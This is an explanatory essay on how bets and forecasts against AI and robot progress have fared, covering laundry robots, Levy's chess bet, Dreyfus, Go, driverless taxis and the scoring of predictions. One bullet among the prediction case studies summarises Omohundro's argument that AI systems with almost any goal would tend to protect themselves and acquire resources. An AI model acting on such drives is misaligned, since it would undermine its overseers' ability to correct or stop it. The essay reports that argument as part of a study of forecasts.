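# Bets against rapid progress in AI and autonomous machines, and how they have fared

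## What does it mean to bet against AI progress?

A bet against progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is a wager or public forecast that some machine ability, its use or its economic effect will not arrive by a given date. Researchers, engineers and economists have made such bets since the 1960s, and many of those still open end around 2030. Some involve money and written terms, while others are just predictions in an interview or blog post that name a year.

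Suppose a respected roboticist writes that robots will not do household laundry by 2030. She knows the field better than most of her readers, so her opinion should count for something. How much depends partly on how often experts like her have been right, and nobody can work that out without knowing what would prove their predictions wrong. Her prediction is hard to check because "do household laundry" could mean that a robot folds a shirt in front of a camera, that families use laundry robots every week, or that people spend less time on laundry than they used to.

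### Capability, deployment and impact

Capability is what a system can do in a test or demonstration. Deployment is regular use by customers or institutions, outside tests. Impact is a measurable effect on output, productivity, jobs or daily life. In 2026, the results for laundry robots differed across these three measures.

Anyone who bet that robots would be unable to fold a shirt has lost. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes control software from the company Physical Intelligence that folded towels and T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. The company had collected no folding data on those arms, only on other, mostly lighter robots. The software got about as far with a shirt as ten experienced operators who steered the same arms by remote control and were also trying the task on them for the first time. The company ran these tests itself, and people are much worse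 at folding when they steer robot arms than when they use their own hands.

Evidence of this kind often comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. The household folding benchmark in *DeMaVLA* (2026) allows 20 trials per task and five minutes per trial, so one failed trial changes the score by five percentage points. The clothes-folding test in *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) changed the arrangement of the objects between training and testing but used the same objects, whereas the items in a family's laundry vary.

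Bets against deployment are harder to judge. In February 2026 the Californian start-up Weave Robotics began shipping Isaac 0, a stationary robot that folds clothes at a table. Jungco (2026), in *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, reports that remote staff correct its mistakes when it gets stuck. Customers use the robot, so a bet against any deployment looks lost, but a bet against deployment of a robot that works without human help still looks sound.

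A bet against AI progress can also be a bet that a new robot will have no visible impact, for example on the time people spend on laundry. Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 0.17 hours a day on laundry in 2025, or about ten minutes (four for men and sixteen for women), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day spent in selected household activities*. That was the year before Weave's Isaac 0 shipped, so it is a decent baseline. The age group includes more than 250 million people, so robots would have to take over at least 2.5 million hours of laundry every day to lower the average by a hundredth of an hour. Weave claimed a little over 2,000 hours of folding in total for roughly its first five months, according to New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties*, so a bet on no visible effect in 2026 looks safe.

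Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, distinguishes the speeds of research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change, and thinks many people go wrong by assuming these speeds are all the same. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses a similar sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion. In his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, he gives language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation, and describes diffusion as starting with individuals who build simple apps and going on to wider adaptation.

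The order also constrains the probabilities. A robot that cannot fold cannot be in regular use as a folding robot, and one that nobody uses cannot save anybody time. So for any one technology and deadline:

P(impact) ≤ P(deployment) ≤ P(capability)

A forecaster who gives an AI ability a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 cannot consistently give its economic effect a 40% chance of appearing by then. So "no impact by 2030" is the easiest of these bets for a sceptic to win, and winning it is weak evidence that she was right about what machines can do.

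### How the terms decide the winner

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide who wins a bet or whether a forecast came true. For example, if a sceptic bets that "no robot will fold laundry by the end of 2026", with no further conditions, the optimist can cite the Physical Intelligence tests to claim a win. If the terms add "in customers' homes", the optimist can still cite Isaac 0. If they add "without human help", the sceptic has the better case.

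The outcome of a bet can also depend on whether it requires human speed. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* covers the French company Gobano Robotics, which claims that its robot folded towels through an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with 99.5% success, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. On those figures, an optimist would win a bet that robots can fold towels reliably but lose a bet that they can match a worker's pace.

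Even "fold" needs a definition. Popular Science reported that LG's home robot took 30 seconds to fold one towel at a trade show in January 2026, but a handler had already laid the towel out in front of it. Engineers who run tests define success beforehand. An earlier Physical Intelligence paper, *π∗0.6* (2025), counts a T-shirt as a success if the robot folds it and stacks it in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. The limit is 500 seconds for a wider range of garments, and one strict version of the test also requires the collar to face up. Public forecasts are almost never this detailed, so both sides can claim victory afterwards.

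The figures needed to settle bets on impact also arrive late. The bureau released the 2025 results of its *American Time Use Survey* (2026) on 25 June 2026. On the same schedule, a bet about laundry time in 2026 could not pay out before mid-2027.

For cars, much of the argument over terms comes down to two grades on a scale published by the engineering body SAE International. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. From Level 3 upward the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, as SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out. The two grades that matter most for bets are these:

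- Level 4: the vehicle needs no human driver within set areas and conditions. The limits may concern geography, traffic, speed or type of road, in the list that ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, gives.
- Level 5: the vehicle needs no human driver anywhere that a human could drive. An older edition's wording, which Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces, covers all road and environmental conditions "that can be managed by a human driver".

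A driverless taxi that serves every street of a city but cannot leave it is Level 4. It could carry millions of passengers and still fall short of Level 5, so the level specified in a bet can decide who wins. The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood specified Level 5 in their bet about cars in 2030, which Atwood announced in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*.

### What a stake reveals

When a sceptic bets on her forecast, the stakes can indicate how strongly she believes it. The philosophers Rabinowicz and Eriksson describe the traditional way to measure this. Suppose a ticket pays a prize S if some claim is true. If a person is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at price C, her degree of belief in the claim is C/S. For example, someone equally willing to buy or sell at 70 pence a ticket that pays £1 believes the claim to degree 0.7.

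Real bettors seldom offer to take either side. They accept one side at stated odds, and that yields only a bound. Let *a* be the bettor's own stake, *b* her opponent's stake and *p* her chance of winning. She gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *a* with probability 1 − *p*, so her average gain is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*

Setting this to zero gives *p* × *b* = *a* − *p* × *a*, and therefore

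*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A bettor's break-even probability is her own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. If she is betting to make money, she must think her chance of winning is higher than that, but the formula doesn't show how much higher.

Suppose Ines stakes £100 against Tom's £900 that a home robot will fold a full basket of laundry unaided by the end of 2030. Her break-even probability is 100/1,000, or 10%. She thinks the chance is 20%, so her expected gain is 0.2 × £900 − 0.8 × £100 = £100, even though she thinks she will probably lose. Over ten such bets on unrelated events, she would expect to win two, collecting £1,800, and lose eight, paying out £800.

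Tom breaks even if the robot has a 90% chance of failing to appear. He puts that chance at 95%, so his average gain is 0.95 × £100 − 0.05 × £900 = £50. Both Tom and Ines expect a profit, and both think the robot probably won't arrive. Tom wins if 2030 ends without it, but Ines's 20% estimate of its chance of arriving may still have been better than his.

Counting bets won and lost can therefore mislead. A sceptic who bets at even odds implies only that she thinks she has a better than 50% chance of winning. One who stakes nine times what he could win, as Tom did, implies a chance above 90%, so a single loss should hurt his reputation far more than hers.

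A bet pays only if somebody can establish that the event took place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* points out that, strictly, the stake therefore measures belief that the event will happen and be verifiable. People also bet for publicity, charity or fun, and when the sum is small relative to the bettor's income, the implied probability is a rough guide at best.

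### Scoring a forecaster

Forecasters who state probabilities are easier to judge, since anyone can score them later without knowing their stakes. The usual measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

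Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they believed. His formula achieves this, and the proof is short. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the score she should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term depends on the probability she states, and it is zero when *p* = *q*, so exaggerating in either direction worsens her expected score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2, double the modern one.

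The table below scores three invented forecasters on five invented events. Each cell gives the stated probability and then the squared error.

| Event by the deadline | Happened? | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot folds a shirt in a laboratory | Yes (1) | 0.05; 0.9025 | 0.20; 0.64 | 0.60; 0.16 |
| A shop sells a robot that folds unaided | No (0) | 0.05; 0.0025 | 0.20; 0.04 | 0.30; 0.09 |
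| A hotel chain uses such robots at every site | No (0) | 0.05; 0.0025 | 0.20; 0.04 | 0.10; 0.01 |
| One household in ten owns one | No (0) | 0.05; 0.0025 | 0.20; 0.04 | 0.10; 0.01 |
| Average time spent on laundry halves | No (0) | 0.05; 0.0025 | 0.20; 0.04 | 0.10; 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.1825** | **0.16** | **0.056** |

Ada, the sceptic, favoured the correct outcome on four of the five events, but she has the worst score because she was very confident about the fifth and got it wrong. Ben, who gave the same answer every time, scored better than she did.

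Ben's answers also happen to be well calibrated, meaning that his stated probabilities match how often the events happened. About 20% of the events that a forecaster puts at 20% should happen, and one in five of Ben's did. But unlike Cleo, Ben could not distinguish a laboratory demonstration from a social revolution. Brier knew that calibration alone was not enough and argued that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1, provided the forecaster has the skill to justify them. The ten rain forecasts in his example scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. A forecaster who knew only that it would rain on three of the ten occasions, and said 30% each time, would have scored 0.42.

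Five events are far too few to show that Ada is badly calibrated. If five unrelated events each have a true chance of 5%, at least one of them will happen about 23% of the time. Forecasts about AI are even harder to judge because they are seldom unrelated. A dozen pessimistic forecasts could all fail in the same year because of one advance in robot hands, or all come true because of one persistent obstacle.

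Scores of this kind distinguish superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, who need not know much about the subject. A domain expert works professionally on the subject but may never have tracked the accuracy of their own forecasts. Neither qualification quite fits a question about robots several years away, because the superforecaster's record comes from shorter-range questions, and knowing about robots doesn't tell an expert how far to trust their own guesses about dates.

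### "No earlier than"

Many pessimistic forecasts include no probability. They only rule out an event before a given year, as in "not before 2030", without predicting when it will happen. Brooks abbreviates this form to NET, for "no earlier than".

A "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right because it fails only if the event happens before the stated date. Suppose a roboticist publicly predicts a laundry robot "no earlier than 2030" but privately expects one in 2032. Her public prediction is wrong if the robot arrives in 2029, but right if it arrives in 2031, in 2070 or never. If it arrives in 2070, her private guess was 38 years too optimistic, but her public prediction still counts as correct.

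A forecaster can often be right in betting against a machine's arrival without any insight into the technology. Suppose a machine that has not yet arrived has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. A forecaster who always says "not within five years" about machines like that will be right 77% of the time. With "not within ten years" she will be right 60% of the time, and with "not within one year" 95%. A long list of correct forecasts may therefore reflect good judgement or merely cautious dates. To tell which, a reader has to know what other informed people expected at the time. "Not before 2030" was a bold forecast if most of the field expected the machine in 2022, but nearly uninformative if most expected it in 2050.

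A "by 2030" forecast has the opposite bias to a "no earlier than 2030" one, since it fails only when the event comes late. A forecaster who gives both kinds of date can be wrong in either direction. Brooks publishes some "by" dates alongside his "no earlier than" ones, and he marks his old dates as too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. Probabilities work even better. If a roboticist says 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2060, each date becomes a yes-or-no question with its own Brier score, and a robot that arrives in 2070 counts against her.

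## How did the early bets against machines turn out?

In August 1968 David Levy, the 23-year-old chess champion of Scotland, bet £500 that no computer program would beat him at chess within ten years. He won, but five years into the bet he also suggested in print that no program would ever be world champion, which proved wrong. Other early sceptics likewise described accurately what the machines of their day could not do, but misjudged how long those limits would last.

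### David Levy's chess bet

Levy was teaching programming at Glasgow University when Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, invited him to a workshop. At a party, Levy beat John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, at chess. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy thought this was nonsense, since he had easily beaten a program by Alan Kotok a few weeks earlier. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalls proposing a £500 bet, more than half his annual salary of £895, without expecting McCarthy to take him seriously. McCarthy called over to Michie, who asked for half the bet.

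They shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978 and wrote nothing down. Because the stakes were equal, Levy needed only a 50% chance of winning to break even on average, though he says he was absolutely certain he would win.

Seymour Papert of MIT then offered to bet that a program would win within five years. Levy told him those terms would be unfair to Papert, who put in £250 on the ten-year terms instead. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had worked on a chess program called COKO, added another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his own share to £500, with a side bet that any program to beat Levy would be one Michie had helped to develop. That brought the total to £1,250, which is easy to confuse with the dollar value of the original £500, "then worth $1,250" according to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982).

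The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy explaining that he saw no point in a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough. By 1978 he had a serious opponent in Chess 4.7, the reigning world computer chess champion, written by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University. They agreed on six games at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. Levy, wearing a dinner suit, sat in a soundproof booth, and the program ran on a mainframe in Minnesota, connected by telephone.

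Levy nearly lost the first game. He admitted in the *Spectator* that November that he had underestimated a sacrifice, and that the program then failed to win an endgame in which it was three pawns up (Levy, 1978). He won the next two games with a strategy of "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully". Programs of the time could calculate only a few moves ahead, so he checked for short tactical tricks and otherwise made quiet moves whose purpose was too many moves away for the program to calculate.

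He then needed only half a point from three games to keep his money, and tried to out-calculate the program. He chose a risky opening and lost. In the fifth game he went back to his do-nothing strategy and won, for a final score of 3½–1½. Some accounts give 4½–1½, but that would require a sixth game. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* has the moves of only five, and Levy says they never played the sixth.

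Levy's loss to Chess 4.7 also cast doubt on a claim by another sceptic. In 1976 Eliot Hearst, a psychology professor and strong player, had written that a current program could win a game against a master only if the master made a freak blunder, "perhaps in a drunken stupor while playing 50 games simultaneously" (quoted in Lichess' *Computer chess*). The loss does not strictly refute Hearst, because he was writing about the programs of 1976 and Levy had taken an unnecessary risk. But the remark was a poor guide to the next few years.

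Michie, McCarthy and Papert paid promptly. Kozdrowicki did not pay or give any satisfactory reply to calls and letters, according to a letter from Levy reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* page. So Levy had risked £1,250 to collect £1,000. If he had known this in advance, he would have needed about a 56% chance of winning to break even.

### Right about the date, wrong about the ceiling

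Levy had set out his wider expectations in *Chess Life & Review* in December 1973, basing them on "the lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades".

| Levy's claim in 1973 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| He would win the bet in 1978 | Right |
| He would still win if the bet ran for another ten years | Right, narrowly: no program beat him in a match until late 1989 |
| No program would gain the title of International Master before the turn of the century | Right only on a technicality, since the chess federation gives its titles to people: a program beat Levy, an International Master, 4–0 in 1989 |
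| An electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book" | Wrong: IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |

He did hedge the last two claims, writing that he was "tempted to speculate".

Levy's reason was largely correct. He and McCarthy agreed that there had been little conceptual progress. When McCarthy sent his cheque in 1978, he wrote that he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program, and that he was sorry the real progress had come from "brute force", meaning programs that examine enormous numbers of positions without much understanding of any of them. But Levy was wrong to think that a program needed conceptual progress to become champion.

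Rough arithmetic shows why it didn't. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking *n* single moves ahead means examining about 35ⁿ positions. The standard shortcut skips lines that a competent opponent would never allow, which at best reduces the multiplier for each move to about √35, or 6. A computer that is six times faster can therefore look one move further ahead. If computers double in speed every two years, gaining that extra move takes about five years and requires no new knowledge of chess. Levy's quiet strategy relied on plans that extended beyond the program's range, which kept growing as computers got faster.

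*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) distinguishes goals that need only "grind", the steady application of work and resources, from those that need "insight", an idea nobody has yet had. Only grind is fairly predictable. Levy thought that winning the world chess championship needed insight, but grind was very nearly enough.

Levy soon changed his mind. Two months after the match, he wrote in his *Spectator* column that the world champion might well be a computer program "within a decade or two". Deep Blue won eighteen and a half years later, making this a much better forecast than the 1973 one. Many specialists took longer to change their minds. In 1984, a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

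In 1979 Levy bet $1,000 that no computer would beat him for another five years, and he won that bet too, beating the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0. He then stopped betting because he could see the programs improving, and put up $1,000 of a $5,000 prize for the first program to beat him. Deep Thought, from Carnegie Mellon University, won the prize in 1989 by beating him 4–0, the score Levy says he had predicted. In 1996 Levy told *Popular Science* that Kasparov could beat Deep Blue 6–0 if he wanted to, and said he would stake his life on it. Kasparov lost the first game but won the match 4–2, then lost the rematch 3½–2½ a year later.

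Levy also made two much smaller bets about the chess ending of king, rook and pawn against king and rook. In 1974 he bet the team that wrote the program CHAOS $100 that they could not get a computer to play it perfectly within a year. They paid up, admitting that they had not even been able to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, who had helped write the Soviet program Kaissa. Levy staked a case of Scotch against Arlazarov's case of vodka, and lost about a year later.

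Ken Thompson, another chess programmer, was at the 1974 tournament and remembered Levy saying that a computer would *never* play this ending, because it took too much looking ahead. Levy's objection was sound for programs that look ahead, but Thompson used a method that didn't need to. A programmer can list every arrangement of the five pieces, mark those where the result is already settled, and work backwards until every arrangement has a known result. A pawn can stand on only 48 squares, so there are at most 64⁴ × 48 arrangements, or about 800 million, and twice that when you include whose turn it is. That was a lot for a 1970s computer, but it was finite.

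### What Dreyfus got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a broader case against AI in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He compared AI research to alchemy and described a recurring pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. Programs of the time manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, but Dreyfus argued that people understand language and recognise objects by relying on context and on unconscious processes that nobody had managed to write down as rules.

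Dreyfus reported in his 1965 paper that a ten-year-old novice had beaten an early chess program in 1960. In the popular retelling, this became a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. He did say that existing programs could not play even decent amateur chess, at a time when optimists had promised a computer world champion by about 1967. In 1967 he played a new MIT program, Mac Hack, and lost. His critics were delighted, but Dreyfus was only a casual player, and Levy still beat the same program easily in 1978.

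Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965 and say he was often right for the right reasons, for example about how much trouble ambiguous language would give computers. He correctly expected the optimism to fade, and he expected good chess programs to take a long time. But they also think it would have been hard for anyone to know in 1965 that he was right. Dreyfus was an outsider with no expertise in computing, contradicting people who had built working systems, and most outsiders who do that are wrong.

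Armstrong and colleagues argue that Dreyfus pushed his argument too far. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", and said that researchers could do "nothing directly towards building machines which can be intelligent". He thought they would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. Armstrong and colleagues point out that by 2014, digital computers had beaten everyone at chess, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and could translate most passages intelligibly. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI's goals were impossible, but they don't accept that reading of the 1965 text.

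The narrow claim that programs built from hand-written symbolic rules would not cope with ordinary language has held up well. Dreyfus's broader claim, that digital computers would not cope with it, has failed, since today's language models run on digital computers and routinely handle ambiguous sentences. They learn from examples of text, so no programmer has to state the rules that Dreyfus thought nobody could state. His broad claim was at least testable. As a reader commented under *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of the Dreyfus analysis, a prediction that no machine will ever do something can be refuted by one success, whereas no amount of waiting can refute a prediction that some machine will one day do it.

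The other four case studies by Armstrong and colleagues are also mixed:

- **The Dartmouth proposal (1955).** McCarthy and three colleagues expected a significant advance from one summer's work. Armstrong and colleagues consider this the most credible forecast available at the time, and it was badly wrong.
- **John Searle (1980).** His "Chinese room" argument holds that a program could converse perfectly in Chinese without understanding it, so it sets no limit on what machines can do. Armstrong and colleagues still extract a forecast from the surrounding discussion, that the symbolic approach of the time would not succeed, and count it as correct.
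- **Ray Kurzweil (1999).** Nine volunteers assessed 172 of his statements about 2009, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Reviews that Kurzweil himself commissioned credited him with 102 out of 108.
- **Steve Omohundro (2008).** He argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues find this stronger as a warning of what could happen than as a claim about what must.

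The five famous predictions cannot show how often sceptics are right, because ordinary forecasts don't become famous and so the five are not a representative sample. The same paper also covers 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, published between 1950 and 2012. Excluding dates after 2100, the predicted dates were scattered almost equally widely among experts (a standard deviation of 26 years) and non-experts (27 years). Although this is no reason to have believed Dreyfus, it is some reason not to have dismissed him merely for being an outsider.

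### Why Go looked so far away

Sceptics had a better argument about the board game Go than Levy had about chess, because faster computers alone were not going to overcome its difficulties soon. A Go player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position. Even with ideal shortcuts, looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 16 (the square root of 250), compared with 6 in chess. Go also has no equivalent of counting pieces, so a program has no quick way to judge the positions it reaches.

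In July 1997, a few weeks after Deep Blue's victory, George Johnson of *The New York Times* quoted Piet Hut, who thought that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. Hut was an astrophysicist who liked the game, though retellings often attribute his estimate to "experts". Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, was much better placed to know. In 2014 he told *Wired* that computers would need maybe ten more years, and added that he did not like making predictions.

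AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

Coulom's ten years turned out to be less than two, and Hut's hundred less than nineteen, so the specialist and the amateur were wrong by almost exactly the same ratio. If each man meant that there was an even chance of success within his period, with the same chance every year, then both forecasts implied a probability of about 12% for a win by March 2016. A win that early was surprising, but it hardly discredits either forecast, and neither man had claimed to be sure.

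The sceptics were also right that brute force would not be enough. DeepMind trained one neural network on the games of strong players to suggest which of the 250 possible moves were worth examining, and another to estimate who was winning, which could not be done by counting. It then improved the system by having it play against itself. This was an insight in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, and Coulom had no good way to predict when it would come.

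### A left turn across traffic

Driving was a favourite example of work that computers could not take over. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy (not the chess player) and Richard Murnane described a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver has to make sense of sights and sounds from other cars, signals, shopfronts and perhaps a policeman. They doubted that a computer could replace him, and their argument was much like Dreyfus's. Software follows rules, but people cannot state the rules they use to recognise what is in front of them, and Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering those rules.

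Levy and Murnane wrote only that putting such knowledge into software was enormously difficult *at present*, except in highly structured situations, although people now often cite the passage as a prediction that computers would never drive. They gave no date, so the claim could not have been settled as a bet.

Events in 2004 seemed to support the early bets against machines. In March, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the most successful, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after a little over seven miles. DARPA repeated the race in October 2005 over 132 miles, and five of the 23 vehicles finished, with Stanford's in first place.

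That was rapid progress for nineteen months, but it is weak evidence against Levy and Murnane, because the desert course had no oncoming traffic. A fairer test came in November 2007, when DARPA held a third competition on the streets of a disused air base, with human drivers supplying the traffic. The vehicles had to merge, give way at junctions and turn left across moving cars, and six completed the course. The winning team, from Carnegie Mellon, relied largely on rules that its engineers had written by hand. Lasers and radar measured where the other cars were, so the software did not have to interpret the scene as a human driver does. The streets were closed to the public, and there were no pedestrians.

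## Were the sceptics right about self-driving cars?

The sceptics were right that the car industry's dates were much too early, and nobody yet sells a car that can drive itself everywhere. They did worse on taxis. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service open to anyone before 2032, but San Francisco has had one since June 2024. He doesn't accept that he was wrong, because people sometimes help the cars remotely.

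### Where driverless taxis stand

In 2019, twelve years after DARPA's race on closed streets, Waymo (originally Google's self-driving car project) started carrying passengers with no driver in the car in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, was unimpressed because riders needed approval in advance, the cars did not run in the rain, and a remote worker monitored every ride.

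In 2022 General Motors' subsidiary Cruise opened a night-time service in San Francisco with about 32 cars. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, describes taking three rides in one evening. The cars took about twice as long as a human driver, partly because they made three right turns to avoid a left turn across traffic, the manoeuvre that Levy and Murnane had used as their example in 2004.

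In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators ordered Cruise off the streets. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) concluded that sceptics might have felt confounded at first but "ultimately validated". General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, after spending $10 billion on it over nearly a decade.

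But by then the newspaper's verdict was out of date. Waymo gave 4 million rides in 2024, according to an email to customers that Brooks (2025) quotes, and the company claims more than 14 million for 2025. An August 2025 estimate reproduced by Brooks put Waymo's fleet at about 1,840 cars: 800 in San Francisco, 500 in Los Angeles, 400 in Phoenix, 100 in Austin and 36 in Atlanta. Waymo planned to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026, for a total of ten cities.

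In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in July, Brooks (2026) expected Waymo to reach ten but also reported setbacks. Waymo had stopped driving on freeways in May because of safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars had caused traffic jams lasting several hours across the north of San Francisco. In January 2025 Brooks had written that if Waymo could not compete with Uber and ordinary taxis within two years, with profit in sight, remotely assisted taxis would be dead as a large-scale idea for at least a decade or two. Those two years are nearly up, and Waymo is still expanding.

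The other American services are much smaller. Amazon's Zoox runs vehicles with no steering wheel in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026 its rides were free and open only to people who had applied, and in July Brooks still considered the service "not really available to the public".

Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he said the fleet would double, which would make about 60. In December there were confusing reports of Teslas driving around Austin with nobody on board, but Brooks says paying customers still rode with a safety monitor. By July 2026, according to Brooks, every Tesla taxi had a human driver on board or in a chase car right behind it.

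Waymo's closest rival in size is Baidu's Chinese service, Apollo Go, which claimed more than 250,000 rides a week with no driver on board in October 2025. Its rides don't affect the bets below, which concern American cities.

The evidence on safety has also changed since the sceptics' best year. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that the promised safety advantage was not holding up. He cited an industry total of 70 million miles, less than 1% of what Americans drive in a day. That is too few miles to compare death rates, since about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven in the US, but injuries are far more common. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities, and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Because such crashes are rare, the true reduction could be much smaller.

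### The Carmack–Atwood bet

In March 2022 John Carmack, a programmer of the video game *Doom*, bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow, $10,000 that fully self-driving cars would be available by 1 January 2030. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice. Atwood published these terms:

- The cars must meet Level 5 of the SAE scale.
- They must be commercially available for passenger use in "major cities", meaning any of the ten most populous in the United States.
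- They must perform all driving tasks under all conditions, except in natural disasters or emergencies.
- A passenger gets in and selects a destination, and the journey then requires no human attention or interaction.

Atwood bet against self-driving cars because he thought everyone was underestimating how hard the problem was. The stakes are equal, but the money goes to charity and Carmack suggested the bet partly to publicise science and engineering, so the bet is weak evidence of how confident either of them was.

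If the bet had specified Level 4, Carmack would have won it five years early. By the end of 2024 Waymo was operating in parts of Los Angeles and Phoenix, two of the ten largest cities, and it plans to add Houston, San Antonio and Dallas in 2026. But the bet requires Level 5, so although customers need only be able to get the car in certain cities, it must be able to go anywhere a human could drive. A Waymo in Phoenix cannot take its passenger to the Grand Canyon. As of January 2026, the company had not said when it would operate in cities that get a lot of snow, and Brooks wrote that nobody was claiming to have reached Level 5.

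Atwood is the clear favourite, with a little over three years left. Carmack's difficulty is partly commercial, because a taxi company can earn most of its money in dense cities with mild weather and has little reason to pay for the engineering that mountain tracks and blizzards would require. Atwood could therefore win even if most of a country's large cities have driverless taxis.

The terms leave room for an argument. SAE doesn't certify vehicles, so manufacturers assign the levels to their own systems, and the published terms name no judge. If a company started selling a car in 2029 that it called Level 5, Carmack could claim victory and Atwood would have to show that the label was false. The clause about "zero human attention" seems to be about the passenger, but Atwood could argue that it also covers remote staff in a control centre.

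### What Brooks forecast in 2018

Brooks used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated forecasts and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. His original post and the 2020 scorecard give these earliest dates for driverless taxis in the United States:

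- **2022:** a first service in a major city, with marked places for pick-up and drop-off and restrictions on weather and time of day.
- **2025:** services of that kind, covering more ground, in ten major cities.
- **2028:** the same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities.
- **2032:** a service in one major city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off locations, even if only within a restricted area.
- **2035:** services on every street of two awkward old neighbourhoods, Cambridgeport in Massachusetts and Greenwich Village in New York.

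Since at least 2023, his scorecards have given 2021 as the date for the first service, although he says he has never changed the wording of his forecasts. The change is probably a copying error, and it doesn't affect the results below.

Brooks grades his own forecasts by colour, with green for accurate, red for too pessimistic and blue for too optimistic. In January 2025 he added a grade called "hemming and hawing", for something that looks like what he said would take much longer but is not what the companies had promised. In January 2026, when none of his driving forecasts fell due, he wrote that his forecasts had held up pretty well and had been a little too optimistic overall.

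In July 2026, eighteen months before its deadline, he marked his forecast about 50 cities correct. To prove him wrong, Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to 50 during 2027, and he had not heard the company say it would try. He is very likely right, but not by a wide margin. If the number of cities doubled every year from ten at the end of 2026, it would pass 50 in the spring of 2029.

But Brooks got the order of events wrong. He expected driverless taxis with marked stops to spread to 50 cities four years before any city had ones that stopped wherever a passenger liked. Waymo could already stop almost anywhere in San Francisco when it served only three cities. In 2018 Brooks thought cities would have to adapt to the cars, with special lanes and areas closed to human drivers. He was right that deployment would be slow, but he underestimated what the cars could do on ordinary streets.

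### Does a car with remote help drive itself?

Brooks admits that the San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had forecast for 2032 at the earliest, and that it came eight years early. He gives two reasons for not marking the forecast wrong. One, which he doesn't rely on much, is that Waymo chooses where to stop and sometimes drops him half a block from his house in the rain, a small departure from the "arbitrary" locations in his forecast. His main reason is that there are "humans in the loop".

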